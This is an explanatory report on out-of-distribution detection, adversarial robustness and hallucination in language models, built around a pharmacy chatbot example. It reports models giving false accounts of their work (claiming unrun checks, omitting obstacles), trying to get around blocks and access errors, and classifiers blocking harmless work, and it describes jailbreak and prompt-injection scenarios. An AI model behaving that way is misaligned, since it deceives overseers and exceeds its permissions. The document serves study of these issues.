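# Out-of-distribution detection, adversarial robustness and hallucination in large language models, and how they are related

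## What are out-of-distribution detection, adversarial robustness and hallucination?

Out-of-distribution detection, adversarial robustness and hallucination all affect how far people can rely on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike a model's training data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Hallucination is fluent output that is false, or that the model's source text does not support.

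A chatbot on a pharmacy's website could face three different problems. One customer asks about a drug that came to market after the model's training ended. Another wants an opioid without a prescription, so he poses as the pharmacy's manager and tells the bot to skip the prescription check. A third asks how long to wait between doses of paracetamol, and the bot answers two hours when the minimum on the packet is four. The first problem concerns where the input comes from, the second concerns who chose the words and why, and the third concerns whether the output is true.

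### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and uses it to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For example, if only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next tokens in a huge body of text as probable as possible. The hidden states are large. In Llama-7b, a model that Meta released in 2023, they come to 131,072 numbers for a single token, according to *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a framework that tests for all three concerns.

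Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | earlier tokens)), where T is the number of tokens and wₜ is the token at position t. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were drawn from four equally likely options.

This procedure returns a next token for any input, so Zelvoritan gets a continuation just as paracetamol does. If the pharmacy wants the bot to treat them differently, someone has to add a check or train the model to reply that it does not recognise the name.

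### Unfamiliar input

A distribution is the pattern of probabilities from which examples come. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as picking out test samples that come from a different distribution than the training data. Its typical case is an image classifier with a fixed list of labels. If a classifier of food photographs receives a selfie, no label on its list is right, and it should reject the picture or hand it to a person. The paper calls this semantic shift, because the categories have changed. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but its category stays the same, as with a pencil sketch of a pizza. A detector gives each input a score for how typical it is and flags whatever falls below a threshold.

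Whether an input should be flagged depends on the kind of shift. Most of the field, according to Yang and colleagues, tries to detect semantic shift and expects the model to cope with covariate shift. The ability to keep answering correctly on unfamiliar input is called OOD robustness. Suppose a customer asks about paracetamol in Shakespearean English. (Song and colleagues used text restyled in this way as their OOD test data.) A detector would be right to flag the message, and a robust model would still answer "four hours". The pharmacy would surely prefer the answer in this case, but would prefer a flag if the customer asked about Zelvoritan.

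Language models do not fit these definitions well. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, and its training data are often secret or too large to search, so researchers use stand-ins such as text in odd styles or text published after the training data end. "Out-of-distribution" in a paper on language models therefore often means "probably unlike the training data, judging by date or style". Yang and colleagues also let the application determine which distribution counts. For example, a question about car tyres is ordinary text for the underlying model, but the pharmacy may still want to flag it as outside the bot's job.

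### Input chosen to cause failure

The usual definition of an adversarial example, from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), is an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts this definition and concludes that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and need not be special in any other way. The fake manager's message would not be adversarial if the real manager had typed the same words.

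Many papers use a narrower sense, in which an adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph with a few pixels changed. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also describes an adversarial example as a "modified" sample. It has separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection, the attacks that matter most for chatbots. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions on a model's output, as the fake manager tries to do. Prompt injection exploits the way an application mixes untrusted text with its designer's instructions. For instance, an attacker might hide a command in a product review for the pharmacy's bot to read.

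Robustness can only be defined relative to what an attacker is allowed to do. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker needs one particular error or any error, how much he knows about the model, whether he or the defender moves first, and which inputs he can use. The inputs can range from a given input with changes nobody could notice to anything the attacker wants to send. The fake manager is close to having that full freedom, since no human reads his message before the bot does.

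Once the limits are fixed, a model is robust in a given case only if it behaves properly on every input the attacker could send. Nobody can try them all, so testers run a set of attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. A model can have a low attack success rate without being robust. If a bot refuses 99 of 100 rewordings of the opioid request, its attack success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker who sends all 100 still gets the opioid.

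Withstanding an attack also differs from detecting it. The pharmacy could filter out messages from fake managers before they reach the bot. That would make the whole system safer, but the model itself would be just as easy to fool. Song and colleagues chose detection because training a large model on attacks to strengthen it takes a lot of computation, while a detector takes little. But attackers can target the detector too. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors of adversarial images, and they partly blame papers that didn't make clear whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

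### False and unsupported output

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or lacks support from external evidence. This definition combines two ideas with separate histories. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Its use for factual errors came later.

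The older usage distinguished intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. This distinction is still standard. For example, the pharmacy's bot might be given a leaflet with the instruction to take a tablet with food. Telling the customer to take it on an empty stomach would be an intrinsic hallucination. If the bot adds that the drug went on sale in 2009, and the leaflet has no date, the hallucination is extrinsic, even though the date may well be right.

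So whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination, but someone who studies factual questions would not. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators always specify a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes priority when two disagree. An output is then a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false according to that reference. Claims that nobody can check are classed separately as "unknown", a category that includes much of what was called extrinsic in the older usage.

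*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines intrinsic hallucination as output that conflicts with the input and extrinsic hallucination as output that conflicts with the training data. It treats factual error as a separate problem. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, it is out of date, but by this definition it has not hallucinated, because its answer matches its training data. That seems a fair description of the model, but an outdated answer, such as last year's dosage advice, can still mislead a user. Other papers count every wrong answer as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes plausible guesses that a model makes when it could have admitted uncertainty.

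### Abstention and refusal

A model can also decline to answer. This is called abstention when the model declines because it does not know, and refusal when it declines because somebody, usually the developer, has judged that kind of request harmful. The bot should abstain on Zelvoritan and refuse the fake manager. The literature uses these words more loosely. For example, the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals over potential harm.

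Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, keep the broad term and sort the cases by cause, using pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. For missing knowledge, they pair "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?", which has an answer, with the same question about the made-up *Starlight Reverie*, which is beyond the model's knowledge. For harm, they pair a request for a tutorial on planning meals with a request for one on picking a front-door lock, which their model should refuse. They also include ambiguity, as in "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which has no single answer until the user specifies which film.

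A model that declines to answer because it lacks knowledge can give almost the same reply as one that declines for safety reasons, so a test that looks only at replies can easily confuse the two. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that both kinds of refusal share much of their machinery inside the model but can still be told apart there. Bang and colleagues made up medicine names by mixing words from the names of real drugs, and asked models from 2024 about them. Google's Gemma models gave no information on the fake medicines, but they would not discuss real ones either, so a test using only the fake names would have wrongly credited them with recognizing what they didn't know.

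### Overlapping cases and separate scales

One exchange can fall under two of the three concerns because they are about different things. Suppose the man who wants the opioid adds a string of gibberish found by a computer search, and the bot complies and accurately explains how the prescription check works. The input is unfamiliar and adversarial, but the reply is not a hallucination.

| Message and reply | Unlike the training data? | Chosen to make the model fail? | False or unsupported reply? |
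|---|---|---|---|
| Question about Zelvoritan; the bot replies that it does not recognise the drug | Yes | No | No |
| Fake manager's order; the bot skips the prescription check | Probably not | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ordinary question about paracetamol; the bot answers "two hours" | No | No | Yes |
| Opioid request with gibberish; the bot accurately explains the check | Yes | Yes | No |

OOD detection is a task, adversarial robustness is a property of a model, and hallucination is a failure in an output. A detector can perform well even when the underlying model hallucinates often. Results for the three share no common unit, so they can't be added or averaged.

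A model's hallucination rate depends on whether it is measured over all questions or only over those the model tries to answer. Bang and colleagues asked models 5,000 short, answerable questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83 per cent of them and got 48 per cent of its attempts wrong. GPT-4o declined 4 per cent and got 45 per cent of its attempts wrong. The two models' error rates are similar over attempts, but over all questions Llama answered about 8 per cent wrongly and 9 per cent correctly, while GPT-4o answered about 43 per cent wrongly and 53 per cent correctly.

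Research on all three problems uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but only for detection. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one, where "abnormal" can mean an unfamiliar input, an attack or a false answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

It is easiest to see by counting pairs. Say a detector gives two abnormal messages the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal messages 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. That makes six pairs of one abnormal and one normal message. The 0.9 beats all three normal scores. The 0.4 beats 0.2 and 0.3 and loses to 0.6. The abnormal message wins five pairs out of six, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

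AUROC measures only the ranking, so the pharmacy still has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, this detector misses one of the two abnormal messages. At 0.35, it flags both, but also flags one of the three normal ones. If that false alarm rate held on a website with a thousand normal messages for every abnormal one, the staff would read about 333 false alarms for each real case, and the AUROC would still be 0.83.

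## Why are these three treated as central concerns for deployed language models?

Suppose the pharmacy tests its chatbot before putting it online. The staff grade its replies to 1,000 questions from last year's customers and find 990 correct. This is a good forecast of the bot's accuracy only if next year's messages resemble last year's and nobody writes messages to make the bot fail. But some customers will ask about new things, such as a drug that did not exist last year. Attackers will also look for wordings that make the bot fail, and even if only one odd wording in a thousand does, an attacker who finds it can send it every day. Even without unfamiliar questions or attacks, the bot will still answer about ten in every thousand ordinary questions incorrectly.

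The main argument for grouping the three concerns is that each is a reason why a system that did well in testing can fail in use. Song and colleagues call them "vital factors" for trust in language models. Their argument begins with a general assumption in machine learning, that future data will resemble the training data. When this assumption fails, a neural network can be highly confident and wrong. An attacker can also change a network's answer by subtly altering the input, and language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently even without an attack. Song and colleagues also mention toxic, biased and insecure output, but they do not explain why those problems fall outside their three.

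All three kinds of failure can look normal. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it gets input it cannot process, but a pharmacy chatbot's made-up advice on an unfamiliar drug can have the same polite tone and tidy dosing schedule as its correct advice on paracetamol. An attacker who tricks the chatbot by posing as a manager knows the attack worked, while the pharmacy sees only another completed chat. With prompt injection, the user may not notice either. He may ask for a summary of some reviews and get a good one, without knowing that the chatbot also obeyed a command hidden in one of them.

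The three concerns overlap, since an unfamiliar drug name or an adversarial attack can lead a model to give a false answer. They are therefore more useful as reasons to distrust a good test score than as categories of failure.

### The case of bias and privacy

Biased replies and privacy leaks can also look normal, so normal-looking output can't be the reason for leaving these problems out. If the bot suggests weaker pain relief to women than to men with the same symptoms, each reply may seem sensible, and only someone who compares many replies will notice the bias. If it tells a customer what his neighbour takes for depression, the reply may be fluent, relevant and true.

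A better reason is that bias and privacy leaks are kinds of harm, whereas unfamiliar input and attacks are circumstances in which harm occurs. These can overlap, since an attack that extracts private data is both a robustness failure and a privacy failure. Bias can also overlap with hallucination. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test, includes questions that the accompanying text does not settle. For example, a passage might say that a young man and an old man both asked for help at a counter, and the question might ask which of them was confused by the app. A model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype and given an answer that the passage does not support.

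But some failures fit none of the three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety and capability tests, describes tests in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Without extra instructions, GPT-6 Astra leaked data in 4.3 per cent of the relevant tests. Adding a policy on when to stop and ask for approval made no real difference (4.5 per cent), although the same policy cut the rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. The testers set these traps deliberately, but many real offices have confusing permissions by accident. A model that sends a file to the wrong colleague in such an office has not been attacked and may not have produced any false statement.

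The list is therefore incomplete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also has separate sections on political bias, child safety, self-harm and elections. Song and colleagues may have had a practical reason for choosing only these three. Their framework is meant to detect abnormal behaviour, and a tester can usually label a single input as unfamiliar or adversarial, or a single answer as false. A tester cannot identify a bias from a single reply if it only appears across hundreds.

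### How often attacks succeed in 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, resisted prompt injection 99.79 per cent of the time in its own tests, up from 96.23 per cent. In these tests, an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to redirect the model with malicious instructions in third-party content. OpenAI also tested attempts by the user to override the developer's instructions, which is roughly what the fake manager does, and Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of them.

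The outside test was harder. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested the model with 1,810 selected attacks from early 2026 as it wrote code, used tools and operated a computer. The attackers' goals included stealing data and making unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

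The number of attempts could explain much of the gap between 0.21 and 8.5 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or about 9 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and the two tests used different attacks. Another reason to give Gray Swan's figure more weight is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra as well as to test it, so the internal result partly measures how well Astra learned to handle GPT-Red's attacks.

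OpenAI took more care over this in its jailbreak tests. Half the prompts in its fixed set came from an attacker that was not used in training. In a second test, attackers could read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it stayed safe on every attempt. A plain attack success rate, by contrast, can be low even when a persistent attacker gets through. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. Both tests covered the model alone, without the classifiers OpenAI adds in its products to catch harmful exchanges.

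Newer models can be less robust than their predecessors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI found these November models less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. He describes the problem as partly mitigated.

Anthropic's results were also mixed. Its Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. On an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, Mythos 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had tested. Yet it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify, such as the fake manager's message, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The pharmacy has some influence over this through the system prompt, the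 standing text that a developer puts before every conversation. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's own website.

Extra safeguards can also block harmless work, as the classifiers that guard Fable 5.1 against cybersecurity misuse still sometimes do. Anthropic accepted this to get a wider safety margin, though it reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

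### False answers to ordinary questions

OpenAI tests for hallucination by giving a new model ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It counts how many of the new replies contain any error and how many repeat the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at settings where the model answers quickly and reasons little. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be far higher than in everyday use, because it chose conversations in which users had already flagged errors.

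The selection also favors errors that users notice, since they can't flag the others. A customer who believes the bot's "two hours" takes the next dose and flags nothing, so the test probably has too few of the convincing errors that do the most harm.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without letting it look anything up. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score, the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones, was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, within the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model. Models that abstain at different rates can have the same net score. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30 has a net score of 30, and so does one that gets 57 right and 27 wrong and declines 16. Someone preparing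 for a quiz might prefer the second model, but the pharmacy would surely prefer the first, so a single hallucination score isn't enough to determine which is better for a given job.

Models that carry out tasks can also give false accounts of their own work. In one test, OpenAI gave its models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message disclosed this. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the disclosure ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol made misleading claims four times as often, such as reporting a check that it had not run. According to Mowshowitz, the trend then partly reversed, and the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

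OpenAI classes these failures as deception and covers them in a different chapter from hallucination. By the definition used here they would count as both, since a claim to have run a check is false if the session record contains no check. But the remedy depends on the cause. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Teaching a model more facts, or training it to abstain when unsure, would do little to prevent this.

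### Unfamiliar input and the missing score

Every language model is given material that was not in its training data as soon as people start using it. The training data of Fable 5.1 end in June 2026, according to Anthropic, and the model came out on 1 September. On its first day, it had no information about a drug approved in July unless it could look the drug up.

It is hard to turn this into a lasting test. Questions about events after a model's training soon go out of date, as Song and colleagues point out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Questions about events in July are certainly new to the older model but may not be new to its successors.

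Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards devote whole sections to attacks and to hallucination, but neither has a section on OOD detection or measures it under that name. OpenAI's tests of whether the model behaves well do include situations "outside Astra's training distribution", which is closer to testing OOD robustness.

OpenAI built two of these tests after Astra's training had finished. One measures whether a model tries to get around a block imposed by a second AI model that reviews risky commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the obstacle is part of the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outer safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

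The 19 per cent shows that good behaviour does not fully carry over to new tests, but it is weak evidence about how models handle unfamiliar input. A test that is new to the model can still resemble its training data, and "access denied" errors are not unusual. These tests also don't measure whether anything detected that the situation was new, so a model could pass all of them without being able to tell Zelvoritan from paracetamol.

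OpenAI has the same problem interpreting its own results. It simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious signs of misbehaviour as with Sol. It cautions that this result does not directly measure safety for outside customers, because their tasks differ from those of its staff. The pharmacy's 1,000 questions from last year have much the same limitation.

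### What the EU and US texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. In the United States, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes twelve risks of generative AI, including harmful bias and data privacy.

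| Text | Unfamiliar input | Adversarial input | False output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Implicit: systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment | Named: adversarial examples, alongside the poisoning of training data | Implicit: providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use |
| NIST profile | Implicit: developers should document how far performance holds beyond the conditions of development | Named: prompt injection, under information security | Named: "confabulation" |

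The EU AI Act uses some of these terms differently from the research literature. Article 15 treats what researchers call adversarial robustness as part of cybersecurity, and uses "robustness" for coping with errors and faults, which is nearer to OOD robustness. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its binding articles, comes closer to OOD detection. It suggests that a system might safely interrupt its own operation when it is operating outside predetermined boundaries. Under NIST's general AI framework, which its generative AI profile builds on, a system should similarly fail safely if someone makes it operate beyond the limits of its knowledge.

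NIST uses "confabulation" about as broadly as this report uses "hallucination". The term covers false content stated confidently, and output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing loan applicants, and not to ordinary customer-service bots. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. Separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These require developers to carry out and document adversarial testing but don't mention hallucination or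 unfamiliar input.

Article 15 also leaves the measure of accuracy open, and tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A language model's measured accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether the benchmark counts questions the model declines to answer.

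## How can a system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A basic OOD detector gives each input x a familiarity score, s(x), and flags the input if s(x) is below a threshold, γ. The usual method, described in *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), is to take familiar inputs that were not used in training and set γ so that 95 per cent of them pass. This requires no examples of unfamiliar input, which is convenient because some can't be collected in advance. For example, a pharmacy can't collect questions about drugs that do not exist yet.

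Ideally, the score would be p(x), the probability of the input under the distribution that produced the training data. Hofmann and colleagues define an OOD input as one whose p(x) is below some small number ε. But nobody knows the true p(x), so every practical score is a substitute for it.

### Scores based on confidence

The simplest substitute is a model's own confidence. Suppose the pharmacy has a small classifier that sorts messages into dosage, delivery and refunds. It computes a logit fₖ for each label k and turns the logits into probabilities with the standard formula, called softmax. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

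s(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It works if the classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones, even if it is overconfident about both. For example, their classifier of handwritten digits was 91 per cent confident, on average, about images of random noise, but it was usually more confident about real digits, so the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

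Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 67 per cent, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, also reflects how large the logits are. In its simplest form, the score is the negative of the energy E(x):

s(x) = −E(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

The energy score is 2.4 for the first set of logits and 12.4 for the second. It works if familiar inputs get larger logits, and Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces this pattern. In one of their examples, an image classifier was 100 per cent confident about a familiar picture and 99 per cent confident about an unfamiliar one, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar ones, the share of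 unfamiliar images that also passed was 51 per cent using confidence and 33 per cent using the energy score.

These scores need a fixed list of labels, which a chatbot doesn't have. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, got around this by using only the logits for the first token of each label, such as "posi" for "positive". They tested four sizes of LLaMA, an early Meta model, with sentences from film reviews as the familiar data and text from other tasks as the unfamiliar data. The energy score's AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.65, so its advantage on images did not carry over. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.78 to 0.94, but only 0.44 to 0.62 when newsgroup posts were the familiar data. The models had not been trained on either classification task, which may explain some of these results.

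### Scores based on the probability of the text

A language model can also score the text itself, since it gives a probability to every token. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logs of these probabilities:

log p(x) = Σ log p(wₜ | earlier tokens)

A text's summed log-probability depends heavily on its length, because each extra token adds another negative number. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used long newsgroup posts as familiar data and short sentences from film reviews as unfamiliar data. With Llama-2-7B, this sum had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that it was higher for the unfamiliar text in almost every pair. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.992, but the reversed score would mostly detect short texts.

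Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes most of the effect of length, but ordinary words can offset a strange one. Suppose a customer writes a polite 20-token question about Zelvoritan, in which 19 tokens have a probability of one half and the drug's name, counted as one token, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity is about 3. A terse question about paracetamol, in which every token has a probability of one eighth, has a perplexity of 8. The question about the unknown drug therefore scores as more familiar.

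Another reason is that the most probable texts are not typical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Nearly all the sequences the coin produces have around 60 heads, because there are far more sequences of that kind. Similarly, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) found that repetition greatly raises a text's probability and easily fools language models used as detectors. Defining OOD as low p(x) has the same problem, because it would count the 100 heads as in-distribution.

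The same paper compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence, measured as maximum softmax probability, using two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With film reviews as the familiar data and reviews of local businesses as the unfamiliar data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987 and confidence had 0.575. The classifier judged whether a review was positive, and it was accurate and confident on both kinds of review because words such as "best" mean much the same in each. When the unfamiliar data were news stories on new topics, confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.602 for perplexity. So confidence tends to miss a change of style or setting, while perplexity tends to miss a new category in a familiar style.

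A likelihood ratio compares two models to cancel out the ordinary words. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) treats a text as a mixture of background, such as very common words, and content specific to the familiar data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues apply the idea to a general language model and a copy of it that has had further training on the familiar data:

s(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

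Both models assign a high probability to "how long should I wait", so those words contribute little to the score. Words typical of the pharmacy's messages raise the score because the tuned model assigns them a higher probability than the other model does. On the newsgroup test, using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

The ratio works less well when the text is unfamiliar to both models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested it on spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, and it scored 0.866, while plain likelihood scored 0.960. Zelvoritan could cause the same problem, since neither model has seen the name. Short questions are also hard, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues got better results on them by scoring the model's answer as well.

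### Scores based on distance

The remaining scores use hidden states. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the hidden states of all the tokens in an input to get one list of numbers, z. They do the same for the familiar inputs and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

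s(x) = −(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. If z has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, being 5 away from the mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance on the first and 25 on the second. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used this weighting to separate 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones and got an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.733 for straight-line distance.

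Mahalanobis distance suits familiar inputs that form a single oval cloud. If the pharmacy's messages form two clusters, one about medicines and one about parking, a message unlike either could lie near the overall mean and look very familiar. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance to the k-th closest familiar example, z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

In a related check, Ganguly and colleagues draw a ball around each familiar example, just big enough to contain its k nearest neighbours, and test whether the new input falls inside any of the balls. These methods make no assumption about how the familiar examples are distributed, but they need enough examples to cover the range of familiar inputs. A legitimate question that customers ask once a year may have no close neighbours.

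Averaging over tokens can also hide what makes an input unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two tokens. The familiar sequences have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unfamiliar ones have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can tell them apart. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to give more weight. In a test on a model trained to summarise BBC articles, with CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as the unfamiliar data, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.54 for nearest neighbours.

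Hidden states can reflect shared vocabulary more than shared subject matter. Ren and colleagues found that, for a translation model, Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished legal text from text like its training data (an AUROC of 0.51). They suggest this happened because the legal text shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

The pharmacy may not be able to use these scores on its own bot, because companies that sell access to a model rarely provide its hidden states. It could instead run a small open model alongside the bot, much as Ganguly and colleagues use three separate models that turn text into lists of numbers. But the score would then measure how far a message is from the pharmacy's collection of examples, so the pharmacy would learn little from it about what the bot had seen in training.

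### New questions and new answers

An input can be familiar even though the right answer to it has changed. If x is the input and y the right answer, the probability of the pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same, as when customers start asking about paracetamol in Shakespearean English. Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive. In the pharmacy example, the regulator might raise the minimum wait between doses from four hours to six, so "four hours" would become the wrong answer to the same question.

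None of the scores above can detect this kind of change from the question alone. They depend only on the model and the text, so the same question gets the same score before and after the new rule. The pharmacy needs a different fix, such as having the bot look up the current leaflet.

Some definitions cover both kinds of shift. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OOD data as data whose joint distribution p(x′, y′) differs from the original p(x, y) by a distance of at most η. It allows the model to answer correctly or say that it does not know. The definition is sensible, but nobody can compute that distance for a large language model without knowing p(x, y).

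### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

Researchers usually cannot search a model's training data because it is secret and very large, but even a perfect search would not determine which inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Most long sentences have no exact match in any earlier text, so someone would still have to decide how similar a sentence must be to the training data to count as familiar.

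A chatbot also has more than one training distribution. It typically learns from a huge body of general text, then from example conversations, and then from ratings of its answers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear which distribution a detector should treat as normal. For example, a one-line instruction might be rare in the general text but common in the example conversations.

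A language model also has no single task. Song and colleagues note that this makes it hard to apply measures of shift designed for one classification task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the model's goals, its tools and even the scoring rule as part of the distribution. If the pharmacy let its bot place orders, for example, "I need more paracetamol" would be as ordinary a message as before, but the right response might now be to order some. The same work warns that a model can look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its training data.

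Researchers can avoid these problems by training a model from scratch on data they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain practically no typos, so misspelled words are almost certainly new to the model. However, a tiny model trained only on children's stories may have little in common with a commercial chatbot.

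For larger models, researchers use three main substitutes. The first is text newer than the training data. This text goes out of date, and it may not be unfamiliar to the model, since an article from last week can closely resemble thousands of older ones. Questions about recent events also tend to mix the two kinds of shift. For example, an election can change the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" while the question stays the same.

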